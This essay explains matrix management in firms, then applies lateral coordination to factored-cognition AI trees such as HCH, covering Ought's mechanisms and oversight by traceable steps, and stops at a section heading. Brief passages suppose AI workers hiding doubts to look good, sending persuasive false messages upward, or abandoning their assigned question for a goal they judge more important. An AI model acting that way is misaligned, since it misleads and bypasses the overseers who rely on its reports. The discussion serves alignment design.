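A linking manager controls money but has no direct authority over people. When the wing manager and the head of fabrication want different things, a machinist has good reason to side with the head of fabrication, who decides the machinist's raises. A matrix corrects this imbalance by giving some people two superiors who both direct and evaluate them, typically one for their specialty and one for their product.

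*Collaborative by Design?* (Sytch, Wohlgezogen and Zajac, 2018) contrasts the matrix with unity of command, the old management principle that each employee has one boss and authority runs in an unbroken line from the top. A firm that adopts a matrix gives up this principle, so it has to specify which boss decides what and what happens when bosses disagree.

### Two products and three specialties

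Suppose the airliner factory treats the wing and the tail as two products and has three specialties: design, fabrication and testing. The matrix has a row for each product and a column for each specialty. Each row has a product manager, each column has a department head, and each of the six cells has a lead who runs a group of eight specialists.

Only six of the 60 people, the leads, have two bosses. The wing fabrication lead, for example, answers to the wing manager and the head of fabrication, while the eight machinists in the group answer only to their lead. The two product managers and three department heads answer only to the general manager.

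The general manager should divide up the decisions before anyone starts work. For wing fabrication, the division might look like this:

| Matter | Head of fabrication | Wing manager |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Sets them | Can ask for an exception |
| Schedule | Says how long the work takes | Sets due dates and the order of work |
| Money | Pays for training and shared machines | Pays for the wing's labor and materials |
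| Staffing | Proposes people | Accepts them or asks for others |
| The lead's appraisal and pay | Shares the decision | Shares the decision |

Now suppose the shop has made 200 brackets from the harder alloy. The head of fabrication requires an inspector to check every bracket for cracks before the batch leaves the shop. The inspector can check 20 a day, so the batch will take ten days, but the wing manager wants assembly to start fitting brackets in two. The lead can't satisfy both superiors, and handles the conflict in these steps:

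1. The lead describes the problem in a few lines and sends the same message to both superiors, so that they start from the same facts.
2. The superiors check who has the right to decide. Inspection is a technical standard, so the wing manager can't waive it. The due date belongs to the wing manager, so the head of fabrication can't postpone it.
3. All three meet for half an hour. The wing manager mentions that assembly will fit only 15 brackets a day. The head of fabrication wants every bracket inspected, but has no technical reason to hold them all until the last one is done.
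4. They agree to deliver the inspected brackets daily. Assembly can start on time and won't run out.
5. The lead records the agreement and tells assembly to expect daily deliveries.

A lead who answered only to the head of fabrication might have kept the whole batch for ten days, while one who answered only to the wing manager might have skipped the inspection. The meeting took 90 minutes of staff time, which cost $150 at $100 an hour.

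Some disputes have no such solution. If the tail manager needs the same inspector that week, the head of fabrication has no technical grounds for putting either product first. If the wing and tail managers can't agree on who goes first, all three should go to the general manager together, with one page that sets out the options. The firm should give them a deadline for doing so, perhaps two days. Otherwise the lead has to choose which superior to disobey.

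A matrix relieves the general manager only if the superiors settle most disputes themselves. Suppose each of the six leads raises one dispute a day. The general manager gets one dispute a day if the superiors settle five, but three if they settle only half, and each of those three has already taken up the time of at least three other people.

### From aerospace projects to the matrix

The matrix came out of the aerospace industry. The Project Management Institute's *The Matrix Organization* explains that aerospace firms had many projects that weren't particularly large but were too complex for any one discipline. Top managers wanted a single person to be responsible for each project but didn't want to pay to make every project "a little empire of its own", so they combined project managers with the existing specialist departments. Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence, who wrote a book on the matrix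 in 1977, guessed that the name appealed to engineers with mathematical training.

Neither of the older structures, functional organizations and project teams, had every advantage. PMI's *The Suitability of Matrix Management for Development Projects* describes a study by Marquis of 38 firms doing government-funded research and development. The study found that functional organizations had a technical advantage but usually went over budget and schedule, and that project teams did better on both. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest this is because a department keeps engineers close to the technology they work with, while a project team puts different specialists under a common manager who can coordinate their tasks.

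The two structures also differ in how managers resolve conflicts. In a functional organization, conflicts usually go up to the general manager. But the head of a product division is accountable for a whole business and so has a reason to negotiate directly with other divisions, as Hax and Majluf (1979) observed in an MIT technical report. If two divisions share a plant, however, at least one division head is responsible for results that depend on a plant he or she doesn't fully control. A matrix is meant to encourage the same direct negotiation while letting products share specialists and machines.

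In a 1971 article, Galbraith described how a firm could move gradually from a functional structure to a product structure. At the functional end, department heads have nearly all the influence over decisions. As the firm adds task forces, teams and product managers, influence shifts toward the products. The matrix is the midpoint, where the two sides have equal power. Beyond it, people belong mainly to product groups, and the specialties keep some influence through their own mechanisms, such as the integrators who looked after programmers in the data-processing department.

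A firm can therefore stop partway or go back a step. Varied, fast-changing products are a reason to move toward the product end, while expensive shared equipment and a need for deep expertise are reasons to stay near the functional end. The factory would need a matrix only if both pressures were strong, for example if the wing and tail designs kept changing but the factory could afford only one set of machines.

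### Who should have more influence

If the point of a matrix is to balance two bosses, projects should do best when neither dominates. Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, tested this in two government laboratories, three non-profits and five companies. They collected questionnaires from more than 2,000 people on 201 project teams, and analyzed the 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members had two bosses.

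Project members rated on a seven-point scale whether their project manager or their functional manager (the head of their specialty) had more influence over several matters. Katz and Allen called a project balanced if its average rating was between 3.5 and 4.5. To measure performance, they asked managers senior to both bosses whether each project was doing better or worse than expected. On average, between four and five managers rated each project, and they largely agreed.

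| Area of influence | Who had more influence | Which projects got the best ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the work | Project manager, in over half of projects | Balanced, but not quite statistically significant |
| Pay and promotion | Functional manager, in almost 80% | Balanced |
| Choosing people for the project | Functional manager, more often than not | No relationship |
| These three areas combined | Functional manager in 44%, balanced in 36%, project manager in 20% | Balanced |
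| The wider organization | Balanced in only 13%, with the rest almost evenly split | Project manager has more |

The lack of a relationship here is surprising, because managers often fight over staffing. Katz and Allen noted that project managers want the best engineers, while functional managers like to move weaker ones onto project budgets.

Contrary to Katz and Allen's hypothesis, projects got the worst ratings when both managers had equal influence in the wider organization. Engineers also thought the more influential project managers were better at getting resources and settling conflicts. Katz and Allen suggested that people can cope with two bosses in their daily work if it is clear which boss has more power in the organization. In the factory, the wing manager and the head of fabrication would share decisions about the lead's work and pay, but the wing manager would have more influence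 with the general manager.

Success could also have made the project managers influential. Katz and Allen therefore looked at managers who had spent less than two years on their project, which they thought was too short to build a reputation from it. The average rating was still highest when the project manager had more influence, at 3.56, compared with 3.22 when the functional manager did and 3.07 when the two had equal influence. This makes reverse causation less likely, but firms may give their most promising projects to managers who are already influential.

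The finding that equal influence is worst depends on very few projects. Each question had complete data for between 66 and 92 projects, and 13% of that is only 9 to 12. The performance ratings are also a problem because they came from senior managers, and an influential project manager is likely to be good at dealing with senior managers. Nobody checked the ratings against delivery dates or budgets.

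Erik Larson and David Gobeli got broadly similar results from surveys in the late 1980s. They asked managers about more than 500 development projects, under structures ranging from purely functional organizations to separate project teams. Managers reported less success with functional organizations and with weak matrices, in which project managers had little authority, than with structures that gave project managers more authority. The sample was larger, but the results still relied on managers' opinions of how projects had gone.

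Katz and Allen's point about pay is useful even if their performance results turn out to be wrong. Two managers may decide a raise together, but if the functional manager alone announces it to the engineer, the engineer will conclude that only the functional manager counts. The firm then has what managers call a paper matrix. Both managers should therefore attend the review and explain the decision together.

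### Two bosses, one boss or none

Firms with a matrix also differ from other firms in many other ways, such as their work and people, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a second boss. A simulation can test several structures on the same work. *When Two Bosses Are Better Than One*, by Levinthal and Workiewicz (2018), compares a hierarchy in which each subordinate has one boss with structures in which subordinates have none or several.

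The simulated work is nearly decomposable, meaning its parts affect each other more strongly within a unit than between units. For example, the wing group may adjust a bracket's dimensions dozens of times, while the tail group needs only the wing's total weight. Levinthal and Workiewicz varied how complex the work was and how cleanly it divided.

*Are Two Heads Better than One*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the model, reports as its main result that having several bosses works best when the organization needs both specialization and integration. In the model, subordinates look for improvements within their own specialty, while superiors look for ways to fit the units' work together. A single boss is better at integrating the units but loses some of the benefits of specialization.

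A much simpler example shows why a second boss might help. Suppose the wing design lead can choose among three solutions, with these scores for technical quality and for how well they suit the wing's schedule:

| Solution | Technical quality | Fit with the schedule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alloy | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Thicker plate | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Bolt-on stiffener | 3 | 9 | 12 |

A head of design who can judge only technical quality picks the new alloy, and a wing manager who can judge only the schedule picks the stiffener. Together they can find the thicker plate. If one solution were best on both quality and schedule, either superior would pick it, and involving the second would add meetings without improving the choice. If the schedule counted three times as much as quality, the stiffener would win by 30 to 28, so the wing manager could safely choose alone.

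This kind of model isolates the search for good solutions. A firm can't use it to estimate how often its managers would withhold information or compete for an engineer's time, and many of the practical objections to the matrix concern these behaviors.

Removing bosses also causes problems. Burton and colleagues reported in 2017 that GitHub, a software company once known for its flat structure, began adding hierarchy in 2014. People had often worked on the wrong projects, and the timing of projects had left gaps in the company's strategy.

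### Adoption and the stock market

If firms adopted the matrix only to solve coordination problems, its popularity would be some evidence that it works. In *Adoption and abandonment of matrix management programs*, Burns and Wholey (1993) examined whether a group of hospitals adopted it for that reason alone. In a hospital matrix, a nurse might answer to both the head of nursing and the head of a heart surgery program.

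Hospitals with more diverse tasks were more likely to adopt a matrix, as the information-processing view predicts. But adoption also depended on a hospital's position in its network of hospitals, on how information about the matrix spread, and on how many others had already adopted it. Some hospitals may therefore have been copying their peers, so a designer can't infer from a competitor's use of a matrix that the competitor needed one.

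The same factors had little influence on which hospitals later abandoned the matrix, so a hospital may keep it after the original reason for adopting it has gone. Global Integration's *Is the matrix organization here to stay?* quotes an earlier 1989 study by Burns, which found that hospital matrix programs were quite stable. This counts against the theory that a matrix is only a stage on the way to another structure. Global Integration, which trains people to work in matrix organizations, takes the stability as a sign that the matrix will last. But hospitals could also have kept their matrices because another reorganization would have been disruptive.

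Sytch and colleagues measured the stock market's response to alliances between firms, which doesn't depend on managers' ratings. They reasoned that people in a matrix get a lot of practice at coordinating, sharing knowledge and managing conflict, which should make them more confident about working with other companies. Matrix firms were more likely to enter complex alliances, such as those with several partners. But investors penalized matrix firms for alliances that covered several business functions. Sytch and colleagues think this may be because these firms had to run complicated structures inside and outside the firm at the same time.

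Share prices reflect what investors expect from an alliance, not how it turns out, and this result doesn't measure how well a matrix handles a firm's internal projects. But a matrix may increase managers' confidence more than their competence, which is another reason not to rely on their own ratings of how well it works.

### Structure, outlook and rewards

Davis and Lawrence, who advocated the matrix, published a list of its "pathologies" in 1978. Two superiors may fight for power, or people may not know who is in charge. Some firms come to believe that a group has to make every decision, which Davis and Lawrence called groupitis. So many people may have to agree that nothing gets decided. A firm can build matrices within matrices, or become so absorbed in its internal relations that it neglects its customers. The extra managers are expensive, and top management may abandon the matrix when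 business is bad. Davis and Lawrence thought a firm could prevent or treat these problems if it recognized them early.

Others were less hopeful. According to a McKinsey Quarterly article based on research that began in 1977, the matrix "often bogs down hopelessly in practice". The research included a literature review and interviews with academics at 20 business schools, so it is better evidence of the matrix's reputation than of its results.

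In 1990 Christopher Bartlett and Sumantra Ghoshal, who studied multinational companies, argued that firms were paying too much attention to structure. They said dual reporting had often produced confusion and turf battles, which distance and cultural differences made harder to resolve. They wanted companies to develop managers who understood the company's overall purpose and could weigh competing demands themselves. A company could do this through recruitment, training and moving people between jobs.

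Galbraith later argued that matrices fail because firms change the structure and leave everything else as it was. *Designing Organizations* sets out his "Star Model", in which a firm has to design its strategy, structure, processes, rewards and people to work together. Hax and Majluf had similarly argued that a firm moving from a functional to a divisional structure also has to rework its accounting, planning, information and reward systems.

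Suppose the head of fabrication gets a bonus for keeping the machines running, while the wing manager gets one for delivering on time. An urgent bracket order means stopping a long job and setting up a machine again, which reduces the head's bonus. Bartlett and Ghoshal would want a head of fabrication who understands why the wing matters, while Galbraith would want to change the bonus. The firm can do both, but the bonus is the better place to start because the firm can change it within weeks and check that it has done so. A head who gives way out of goodwill may also be less willing to do so a few months later.

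Galbraith's answer, like his claim about slack, is hard to disprove, because someone can always find a mismatched process or reward after a matrix fails. Katz and Allen found that projects did better when both managers influenced pay. This is consistent with Galbraith's view, but they didn't set out to test it.

Vantage Partners' *Lost in the Matrix Organization* also attributes slow, poor decisions to competing goals and ambiguous reporting lines. It draws on a study the consultancy ran from 2013 to 2018, and it reports that market leaders succeed despite this complexity. So these problems may be common without causing a company to fail.

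Vantage Partners also found that the matrix had become the predominant design for organizations of all sizes, but that finding depends on what counts as a matrix. In Quality Digest's *The Multiple Boss Dilemma* (2016), the Wharton professor Matthew Bidwell describes many current arrangements as "lightweight matrices", in which an employee has one clear boss but also has to accommodate a lot of requests from someone else. In Galbraith's terms, that is closer to a team with an integrator than to a matrix, because the second person doesn't share the boss's authority. This arrangement may be a sensible compromise for firms that want more coordination without dual appraisals.

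Researchers in organization design now put less emphasis on finding one permanent structure. They increasingly hold that firms keep losing the fit between their structure and their circumstances and have to restore it. On that view, a firm should decide in advance how it will tell that its matrix no longer suits the work.

### Signs that a matrix is failing

The general manager could check these things every month. The thresholds are only starting points.

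| Check | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each lead privately who decides their raise | Nearly all name the same superior | The matrix exists only on paper |
| Look at the leads' task lists | A lead keeps separate priorities for each superior | The superiors aren't talking to each other |
| Find the age of the oldest open dispute | It is regularly past the two-day deadline | Too many people have to agree |
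| Count the disputes that reach the general manager | They are more than a third of the total | Decision rights are unclear, or rewards conflict |
| Count the people with two superiors | The number grows beyond the six leads | Managers are adding matrices within the matrix |

A month with no disputes is also suspicious. The superiors may have learned to work together, or the leads may have stopped reporting conflicts and started quietly choosing a side. To find out, the general manager can ask the leads how they made two or three recent decisions in which quality and schedule conflicted. If they put the schedule first every time, the head of the specialty has probably lost any real influence.

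These checks show whether the matrix is operating as planned, but the firm also needs to know whether the work has improved. Before the change, it should record how many deliveries are late, how many parts need rework and how long disputes take to settle. It could then introduce the matrix for the wing first and leave the tail as it was. If both improve equally, something other than the matrix probably caused the improvement.

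Small samples can mislead here. Suppose late wing deliveries fell from 12 of 60 before the change to 6 of 60 afterwards. A difference this large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. The same percentages over 240 deliveries in each period would be much more convincing.

If the matrix isn't working, the firm should first check whether the two superiors have clear decision rights and compatible bonuses. If fixing those doesn't help, it can move one step along Galbraith's range. When shared machines and expertise matter most, the leads can report only to their department heads again, with the wing manager keeping a budget. When most disputes come from changes to one product, the firm can move that product's specialists into their own group. Either way, it should tell the leads who will decide their next raise.

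## Conditions for adding lateral relations to factored cognition

Many problems in matrix structures arise because people want different things. The head of fabrication may want to protect a bonus while the wing manager wants to meet a delivery date. In factored cognition, every worker could be a copy of one AI model with the same goal. A designer who borrows advice from organization design therefore has to separate what addresses limited attention from what addresses rivalry.

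### What carries over from firms

The advice about attention should carry over. Galbraith based his 1974 argument on Simon's theory of cognitive limits, so it applies to any decision maker with limited attention whose task keeps raising questions. AI agents fit that description. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a conference talk in which Raj Navakoti described agents as having a fifteen-minute memory limit. They reason and write code well, but they lack the company-specific knowledge that would make their answers useful. Ought deliberately gave its workers the same memory limit.

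Jay Galbraith (2024) warns that people may find it hard to make lateral decisions against their own interests unless the firm rewards them for taking the view of the whole enterprise. Another challenge on the same list is a greater need for information. Copies of one model have no careers or bonuses to protect, but they need the information as much as people do.

| Advice for firms | Problem it addresses | Would a tree of copies need it? |
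|---|---|---|
| Settle questions below an overloaded manager | Limited attention | Yes |
| Choose a liaison who understands both departments | Different vocabulary and knowledge | Partly, since copies share a vocabulary but have read different things |
| Say in advance what members can commit | Unclear authority | Yes, because workers share a budget |
| Give an integrator control of money | Departments that ignore persuasion | Probably not |
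| Have both bosses decide pay | Loyalty to whoever sets the raise | Only if training rewards workers separately |

Copies could still come into conflict if their instructions give them different goals. Simon's two officials in Milwaukee agreed on the purpose of the playgrounds but fought anyway. Similarly, a worker told to find the cheapest plate may defend one that a worker told to minimize machining time wants to avoid. The parent can fix this by rewording the questions, which is easier than changing a bonus scheme. Training could cause a problem that is harder to fix. If a developer rewards each worker for how good its own answer looks, workers may learn to hide their doubts.

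Incentives also matter if the workers are people. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of ways to combine many short pieces of work, notes that people differ in knowledge, motivation and ability. It suggests occasionally using the system itself to determine what reward a contribution deserves. The system could then learn to predict these evaluations from signals that take less work to obtain.

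### Would trees fail for the same reasons as firms?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that shared goals would not be enough to make factored cognition work. Wentworth called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and noted that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help. Startups of about 20 people also had many coordination problems, even though nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed. Wentworth presented the essay as a deliberately one-sided rant, but its argument is specific enough to examine.

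Wentworth thinks the main shortage is of good ways to divide a problem. Companies still struggle to find them, even though anyone who could do so reliably would make a lot of money. In Wentworth's example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows how to write one will usually produce a worse contract than a business owner who also knows the law. Each has trouble telling which facts the other needs, even though neither wants to mislead the other.

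Judging the answers is hard for a similar reason. A parent who knows too little to tell an expert from a confident fraud can ask another worker to decide, but then has to judge whether that worker can tell the difference.

Wentworth's experimental evidence came from Ought's Relay, in which participants took turns of a few minutes on a programming puzzle and left notes in a shared document. One participant told Wentworth that people spent their turns catching up and repeated each other's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn.

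Another researcher had predicted much of this before anyone played. For one hard puzzle, the researcher expected the relay to need over 50 times as long as a single person, or more than 250 hours, which would take at least 1,500 people working ten-minute turns. On an easier puzzle, the researcher thought the fifth person might ignore the first four. The result shows that handovers can create a lot of extra work when turns are short. It is weaker evidence about trees, because Relay's participants could not delegate separate questions.

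Some critics replied that workers in a tree would all want the same thing. Economic theories of the firm attribute much of a firm's waste to conflicting interests, and most of that waste disappears from the models if everyone has the same interests. Wentworth answered that incentives such as prices also carry information, which people need even when they agree on the goal.

A story from the debate supports Wentworth on this. Early in the covid pandemic, a group of housemates spent hours each week negotiating what they could do. They then agreed that each person could do anything, but would pay the house a dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of infection. They trusted each other to report honestly, and the charge still removed most of the negotiation, because nobody had to explain how much a particular walk or meal was worth to them.

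Other critics argued that HCH has enough labor to spend more than 99% of it on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing each other. A good way for copies to work together also has to be developed only once, whereas a firm has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted the argument about training, but thought that anyone whose proposal depends on such a protocol should say so and test it on people now.

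Extra teams help most if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten teams study the cracked bracket, and each has a 70% chance of missing the link between the alloy and the machining hours. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Copies of one model that receive the same question are likely to overlook the same things, and in the worst case all ten miss the link 70% of the time. If only one team finds it, the parent still has to recognize that this team is right and the other nine are wrong.

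Labor also limits real trees. Christiano once guessed that a tree of ten levels might get from no calculus to roughly general relativity if each person had a day to think and ten questions to ask, and if the workers could use pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic. Ten levels contain 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, so the answer would take about 1.1 billion working days.

Nobody in this debate had results from a large tree of aligned workers, so they relied heavily on their experience of companies. Wentworth's argument still gives a designer a reason to consider lateral relations, even between copies that aren't rivals. In the bracket example, the materials worker had no motive to hide the harder alloy from the fabrication worker. The argument also suggests expecting only modest gains, since many firms that coordinate badly already have liaisons and task forces.

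### Workers who leave too early

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, raised a more specific objection. He thinks of a person's understanding as a large number of small routines that mostly stay idle. Each one contributes something when it detects a particular kind of situation.

The rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac is false in some cases, but a programmer can use it safely because other routines check for the exceptions. One might detect a file path, and another a call to a system library.

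In a meeting, an engineer can sit silently for half an hour, then warn a colleague that an idea they just suggested failed when the engineer tried it last week. A worker in factored cognition delivers a report and leaves, so it isn't there to give such a warning. Byrnes was "cautiously pessimistic" about the approach for this reason.

The fabrication worker in the bracket example may know that harder alloys take longer to machine, but has already finished by the time the materials worker mentions a harder alloy.

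The parent could bring the workers back and show each one the others' answers. With six workers, this takes 6 × 5 = 30 readings, and another 30 if the answers change. Each worker could instead list the facts that would alter its answer, such as a different alloy, and the system would look only for those. This takes less work, but it catches only the facts that workers think to list, whereas the engineer in the meeting did not have to predict that someone would bring up last week's failed idea.

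### Five tests for a lateral device

Byrnes's objection is a reason to let workers hear from one another. Ought had its own reasons for keeping them apart, and a lateral device should not give up the benefits of that isolation. The design implies five tests:

1. Each worker's view stays within a fixed limit.
2. No unrecorded state persists from one step to the next.
3. A checker can trace every influence on an answer.
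4. Each worker has one well-defined party to serve.
5. A budget pays for every step.

The limit on a worker's view applies however much the system stores. Ought wanted the visible part of a workspace to have a fixed size so that the human policy, which maps what a worker sees to what the worker does, would be finite. The limit also lets a checker read everything that the worker read. An open discussion among all the workers would exceed this limit. If 40 workers each post a 300-word note, everyone has to read 12,000 words, which takes 48 minutes at 250 words a minute, but each worker has only 15 minutes.

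Unrecorded state is a problem even in ordinary delegation, because a worker keeps thinking while waiting for answers. Ought considered pausing the worker's clock during the wait, but this would give the worker extra thinking time. It also considered having the worker write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, but this would limit what the worker could do with them. Ought preferred to pause the clock and give the workspace, with any written notes, to a new person after each sub-question.

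A liaison would fail this test by remembering that the foreman sounded doubtful and letting this affect later answers without writing it down. A designer can check for this by replacing the worker between two messages. If the answers change more than they normally do between workers, something important was missing from the record. An AI worker is easier to replace than a human one because a developer can restart the same model from the same text. That text has to include any private notes the model keeps.

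Influences need to be traceable because people would supervise the system by checking its steps. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends this kind of supervision partly because some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, have no outcome to judge yet. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* describes someone periodically auditing a random printout of the work. If a tree has 1,000 steps and the checker reads 50 at random, they have only a 5% chance of reading any particular faulty step. But if the final answer looks wrong and every step lists its inputs, the checker can work backward, and in a tree with five levels may need to read only five steps. The checker could not trace an error back through an unrecorded call between two workers.

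An influence can be harmful even if it can be traced. Wentworth worried that a worker deep in the tree might ignore its question and return an urgent message for the person at the top. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and parents would tend to pass on the most persuasive ones, whether or not they were true.

Christiano had discussed a related danger with the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that many limited agents could add up to a powerful understanding unless they were running a program they did not understand. Christiano answered that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, and that the aim was to combine weak agents without adding harmful pressures. A message board where workers repeat whatever convinces them could add such a pressure, even with a complete log.

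The test about whom a worker serves comes from Ought's taxonomy. A worker's job is to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that created it, and Ought warned that this job becomes less clear if a change can affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent.

Suppose the materials worker can edit a shared entry for the plate, which every other worker reads. The parent asked for a cheap plate, but fabrication needs one that is easy to machine and testing needs one that won't crack. The materials worker has to weigh the effects of its edit on workers whose questions it has never seen. If it reports to the parent instead, it only has to be useful to the parent, who knows what the answer is for and can decide who else should hear it. For this reason, Ought preferred data that workers cannot overwrite. A worker who changes something creates a new version, and the old version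 stays the same for anyone who has it.

A worker can also go wrong by trying to do as much good as possible. *Epistemology of HCH*, extending an argument Joe Collman made about AI debates, argues that such a worker may ignore a narrow question and answer a more important one, such as how to cure a cancer. Galbraith wanted integrators to put the whole firm's goals above any one department's. In a tree, a worker with similar priorities could leave its parent without the machining estimate the parent asked for.

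Counting every step against a budget keeps the total work finite. Ought hoped to guarantee that any achievable quality of answer could be reached with a finite amount of computation. A parent gets back any budget a child doesn't use. If a parent with 100 calls gives the materials worker up to 30, and that worker uses 12, the parent has 88 left.

Messages between workers would breach this limit if they didn't count against a budget. The materials and fabrication workers could query each other's figures 500 times while the parent's budget stayed the same. It makes more sense to count each message against the budget of the worker who asks than the one who answers, because otherwise the workers with the most useful knowledge would run out first.

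### Pointers, follow-ups and persistent workspaces

Ought's taxonomy already has several ways for one worker to use another's work. These come close to lateral relations, although most still go through a parent.

The simplest is a pointer to data, written with a number sign. A worker who receives "What is #1 times #2?" can open either number or pass it on unopened. Pointers let workers work with data too large for any one of them to read. For example, a worker summarizing a book can open #1 to see the first sentence and a pointer to the rest. In the airliner factory, the parent could give two workers a pointer to the same 400-page vibration report, and each would open only the pages it needed.

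Pointers also save work, because if a worker decides what to do without opening #1, the system can reuse that decision whatever #1 contains. For example, a worker who finds the length of a list by removing one item and asking for the length of the remainder takes the same steps for every non-empty list.

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, worked out how much pointers add in theory. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) assumes that the human alone can solve any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, but nothing harder. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The human gets help from a perfectly trained model. To solve a harder problem, each worker carries out one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and passes the machine's new state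 to the next worker.

Pointers let the tape have any length, because a worker sees the current symbol and has links to the tape on either side. Without pointers, each message has to contain the whole tape, so the tape can't outgrow what a worker can copy. Hubinger proved that the version with pointers can solve every problem a computer can solve in finite time. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later showed that the version without them can solve at least every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Both proofs assume perfect training and place no practical limit on the number of steps. They leave open whether real workers would know what to write in the messages.

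Pointers to workers use an at sign. In Ought's example, @1 stands for a worker who hasn't seen any messages. Someone asks @1 for the size of a football field and gets an answer, 4,351 square meters, along with a new pointer, @2, which refers to the same worker after the exchange. A follow-up to @2 can therefore ask about a soccer field without repeating that the question is about size. The reply comes with a third pointer, @3. All three pointers remain usable, and a message to @1 would still reach a worker who hasn't seen either exchange.

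This would help the parent with the bracket. After learning about the harder alloy, it could tell the version of the fabrication worker that made the first estimate, instead of explaining everything to a new worker. People can't return to an earlier state of mind, so with human workers Ought would give the old workspace to someone new and rely on the notes in it.

Workers can also put these pointers in messages. In one of Ought's examples, a worker asks @1 to have @2 and @3 debate question #1 and return their arguments. The two debaters don't need to share a parent, so this is the closest the taxonomy comes to letting workers from different branches interact.

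Follow-up messages come from Christiano's strong HCH proposal. The original version, in which a worker answers once and can't be asked anything further, is now called weak HCH. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of the agenda, also gives strong HCH an external memory that all the workers can read and write. If workers could overwrite that memory, it would have the same problem as the shared entry for the plate.

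Persistent workspaces let workers revise an answer after they have sent it. For example, the answer to "How many cars are there in the US?" starts as "I don't know", and a series of workers make small improvements to it. When an answer changes, the system marks the parent's workspace as stale, meaning someone needs to look at it again. It does the same to the child's workspace when the parent rewords a question.

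Suppose the materials answer changes from the old alloy to the harder one. The parent's workspace becomes stale, and a new worker there sees the change and adds the harder alloy to the fabrication question. That makes the fabrication workspace stale, and a worker there revises the hours. This partly answers Byrnes, because the fabrication workers get a second chance to respond. But they learn of the change only through the parent's workspace, so if the worker there doesn't see why the alloy matters, they never find out.

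Ought left some problems with persistence open. No worker sees more than one workspace, so the system needs a rule for choosing which workspace to work on next. Ought thought that cycling through them all might be good enough in theory. It was also unsure how to combine budgets with workspaces that never close, and suggested starting each one with a small budget that the parent could raise later. Errors are also a concern, because if each step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Revision could correct these mistakes, but each revision could also go wrong.

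Finally, a worker can inspect the whole computation. The command "Reflect" returns a pointer to the tree of workspaces, which the worker can ask others to examine. They might report where the budget went, or whether any part of the tree involved a search through more than a million options. If the pointer also covers the workspaces above, a worker in a child workspace can find out which unit the parent workspace needs without asking. A worker could also use the pointer to look for two answers that mention different alloys.

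Ought saw a circular problem here. Workers who each see a small part of a large tree have to combine what they find to understand the whole. A system that could do this well might already be able to solve the problem it is stuck on. Looking for mismatched alloys is easy once somebody has thought to do it, but finding an unknown inconsistency among 10,000 workspaces is much harder.

None of these mechanisms handles objects that change when someone uses them, such as the factory's only vibration test machine. Ought proposed a pointer for such objects that workers cannot copy, written with an ampersand. A worker who passes &1 to someone else loses access to it. Sending a message to &1 uses it up, and the reply comes with a new pointer, &2. Two workers therefore can't run conflicting tests on the machine at the same time.

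### Reuse instead of division

Strong HCH may remove the reason to divide a problem. Christiano planned to train each new AI model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the previous model. In weak HCH, a copy answers once, so the person has to break up a hard question. In strong HCH, the person could keep sending follow-ups to one copy. One critic pointed out that if this copy is already more capable than the person, the person may add nothing useful by managing it. The tree then shrinks to one long conversation, without small separate steps for a checker to examine. The developer could tell people not to do this, but would give up some capability for safety.

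The fixed view is a partial answer. If a worker can see 3,000 words, and each follow-up and its reply add 300, ten exchanges fill the view. The system then has to put older exchanges behind pointers, and the worker has to choose which ones to open or ask other workers to read them. Long problems would still need to be divided, even though the same worker can return.

This answer depends on the size of the view. An AI model that can read 100,000 words at once could handle the entire bracket problem in one conversation, and might do it well, as Yuan and colleagues' single agent did on some coding tasks. The designer should therefore set the limit by how much a checker can review in one step, even if the model can read more. A person reading 250 words a minute takes 12 minutes to read 3,000 words.

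## Fitting each lateral device into a tree of bounded workers

A worker that can read only as much as a checker can review will often be unable to read everything its children write. Suppose the limit is 12,000 tokens (the small units in which AI models read text), which is about 9,000 words, or 36 minutes of a checker's time. If eight children each write 3,000 tokens, their parent receives 24,000 tokens, twice its limit.

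Some current systems isolate sibling agents from one another. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent can start subagents that start their own, three levels deep by default, with no shared memory or channel between siblings. In *Hermes* (2026), subagents see only their own task, and the parent sees only their compact reports. Neither arrangement would let the fabrication worker learn that the bracket needs a harder alloy.

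Each of Galbraith's devices has a possible counterpart in a tree. These counterparts are original, untested proposals that build on Ought's mechanisms, except where the text names a source.

| Device | Who creates it | What it reads | What it returns | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | A worker, with a pointer from its parent | A sibling's saved state and one question | A short reply to the asker | The question, the reply and the version of the sibling |
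| Liaison | The parent | Two siblings' reports | A short memo to the parent | Both reports and the memo |
| Task force | The lowest ancestor that the affected branches share | Extracts from every affected branch | A decision or two options, to that ancestor | The extracts, who chose them and the answer |
| Standing team | The same ancestor | A new case and the written state from the last one | A decision and an updated state | Every version of the state |
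| Integrator | The parent, or a rule that detects conflict | The conflicting answers | A proposed solution, to the parent | What triggered it and the original answers |
| Linking manager | The shared ancestor | Requests and the remaining budget | Grants and refusals | Each grant and the new balance |
| Matrix | Two parents | Instructions from both | One answer to both | Which parent gave each instruction |

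### Direct contact with a frozen sibling

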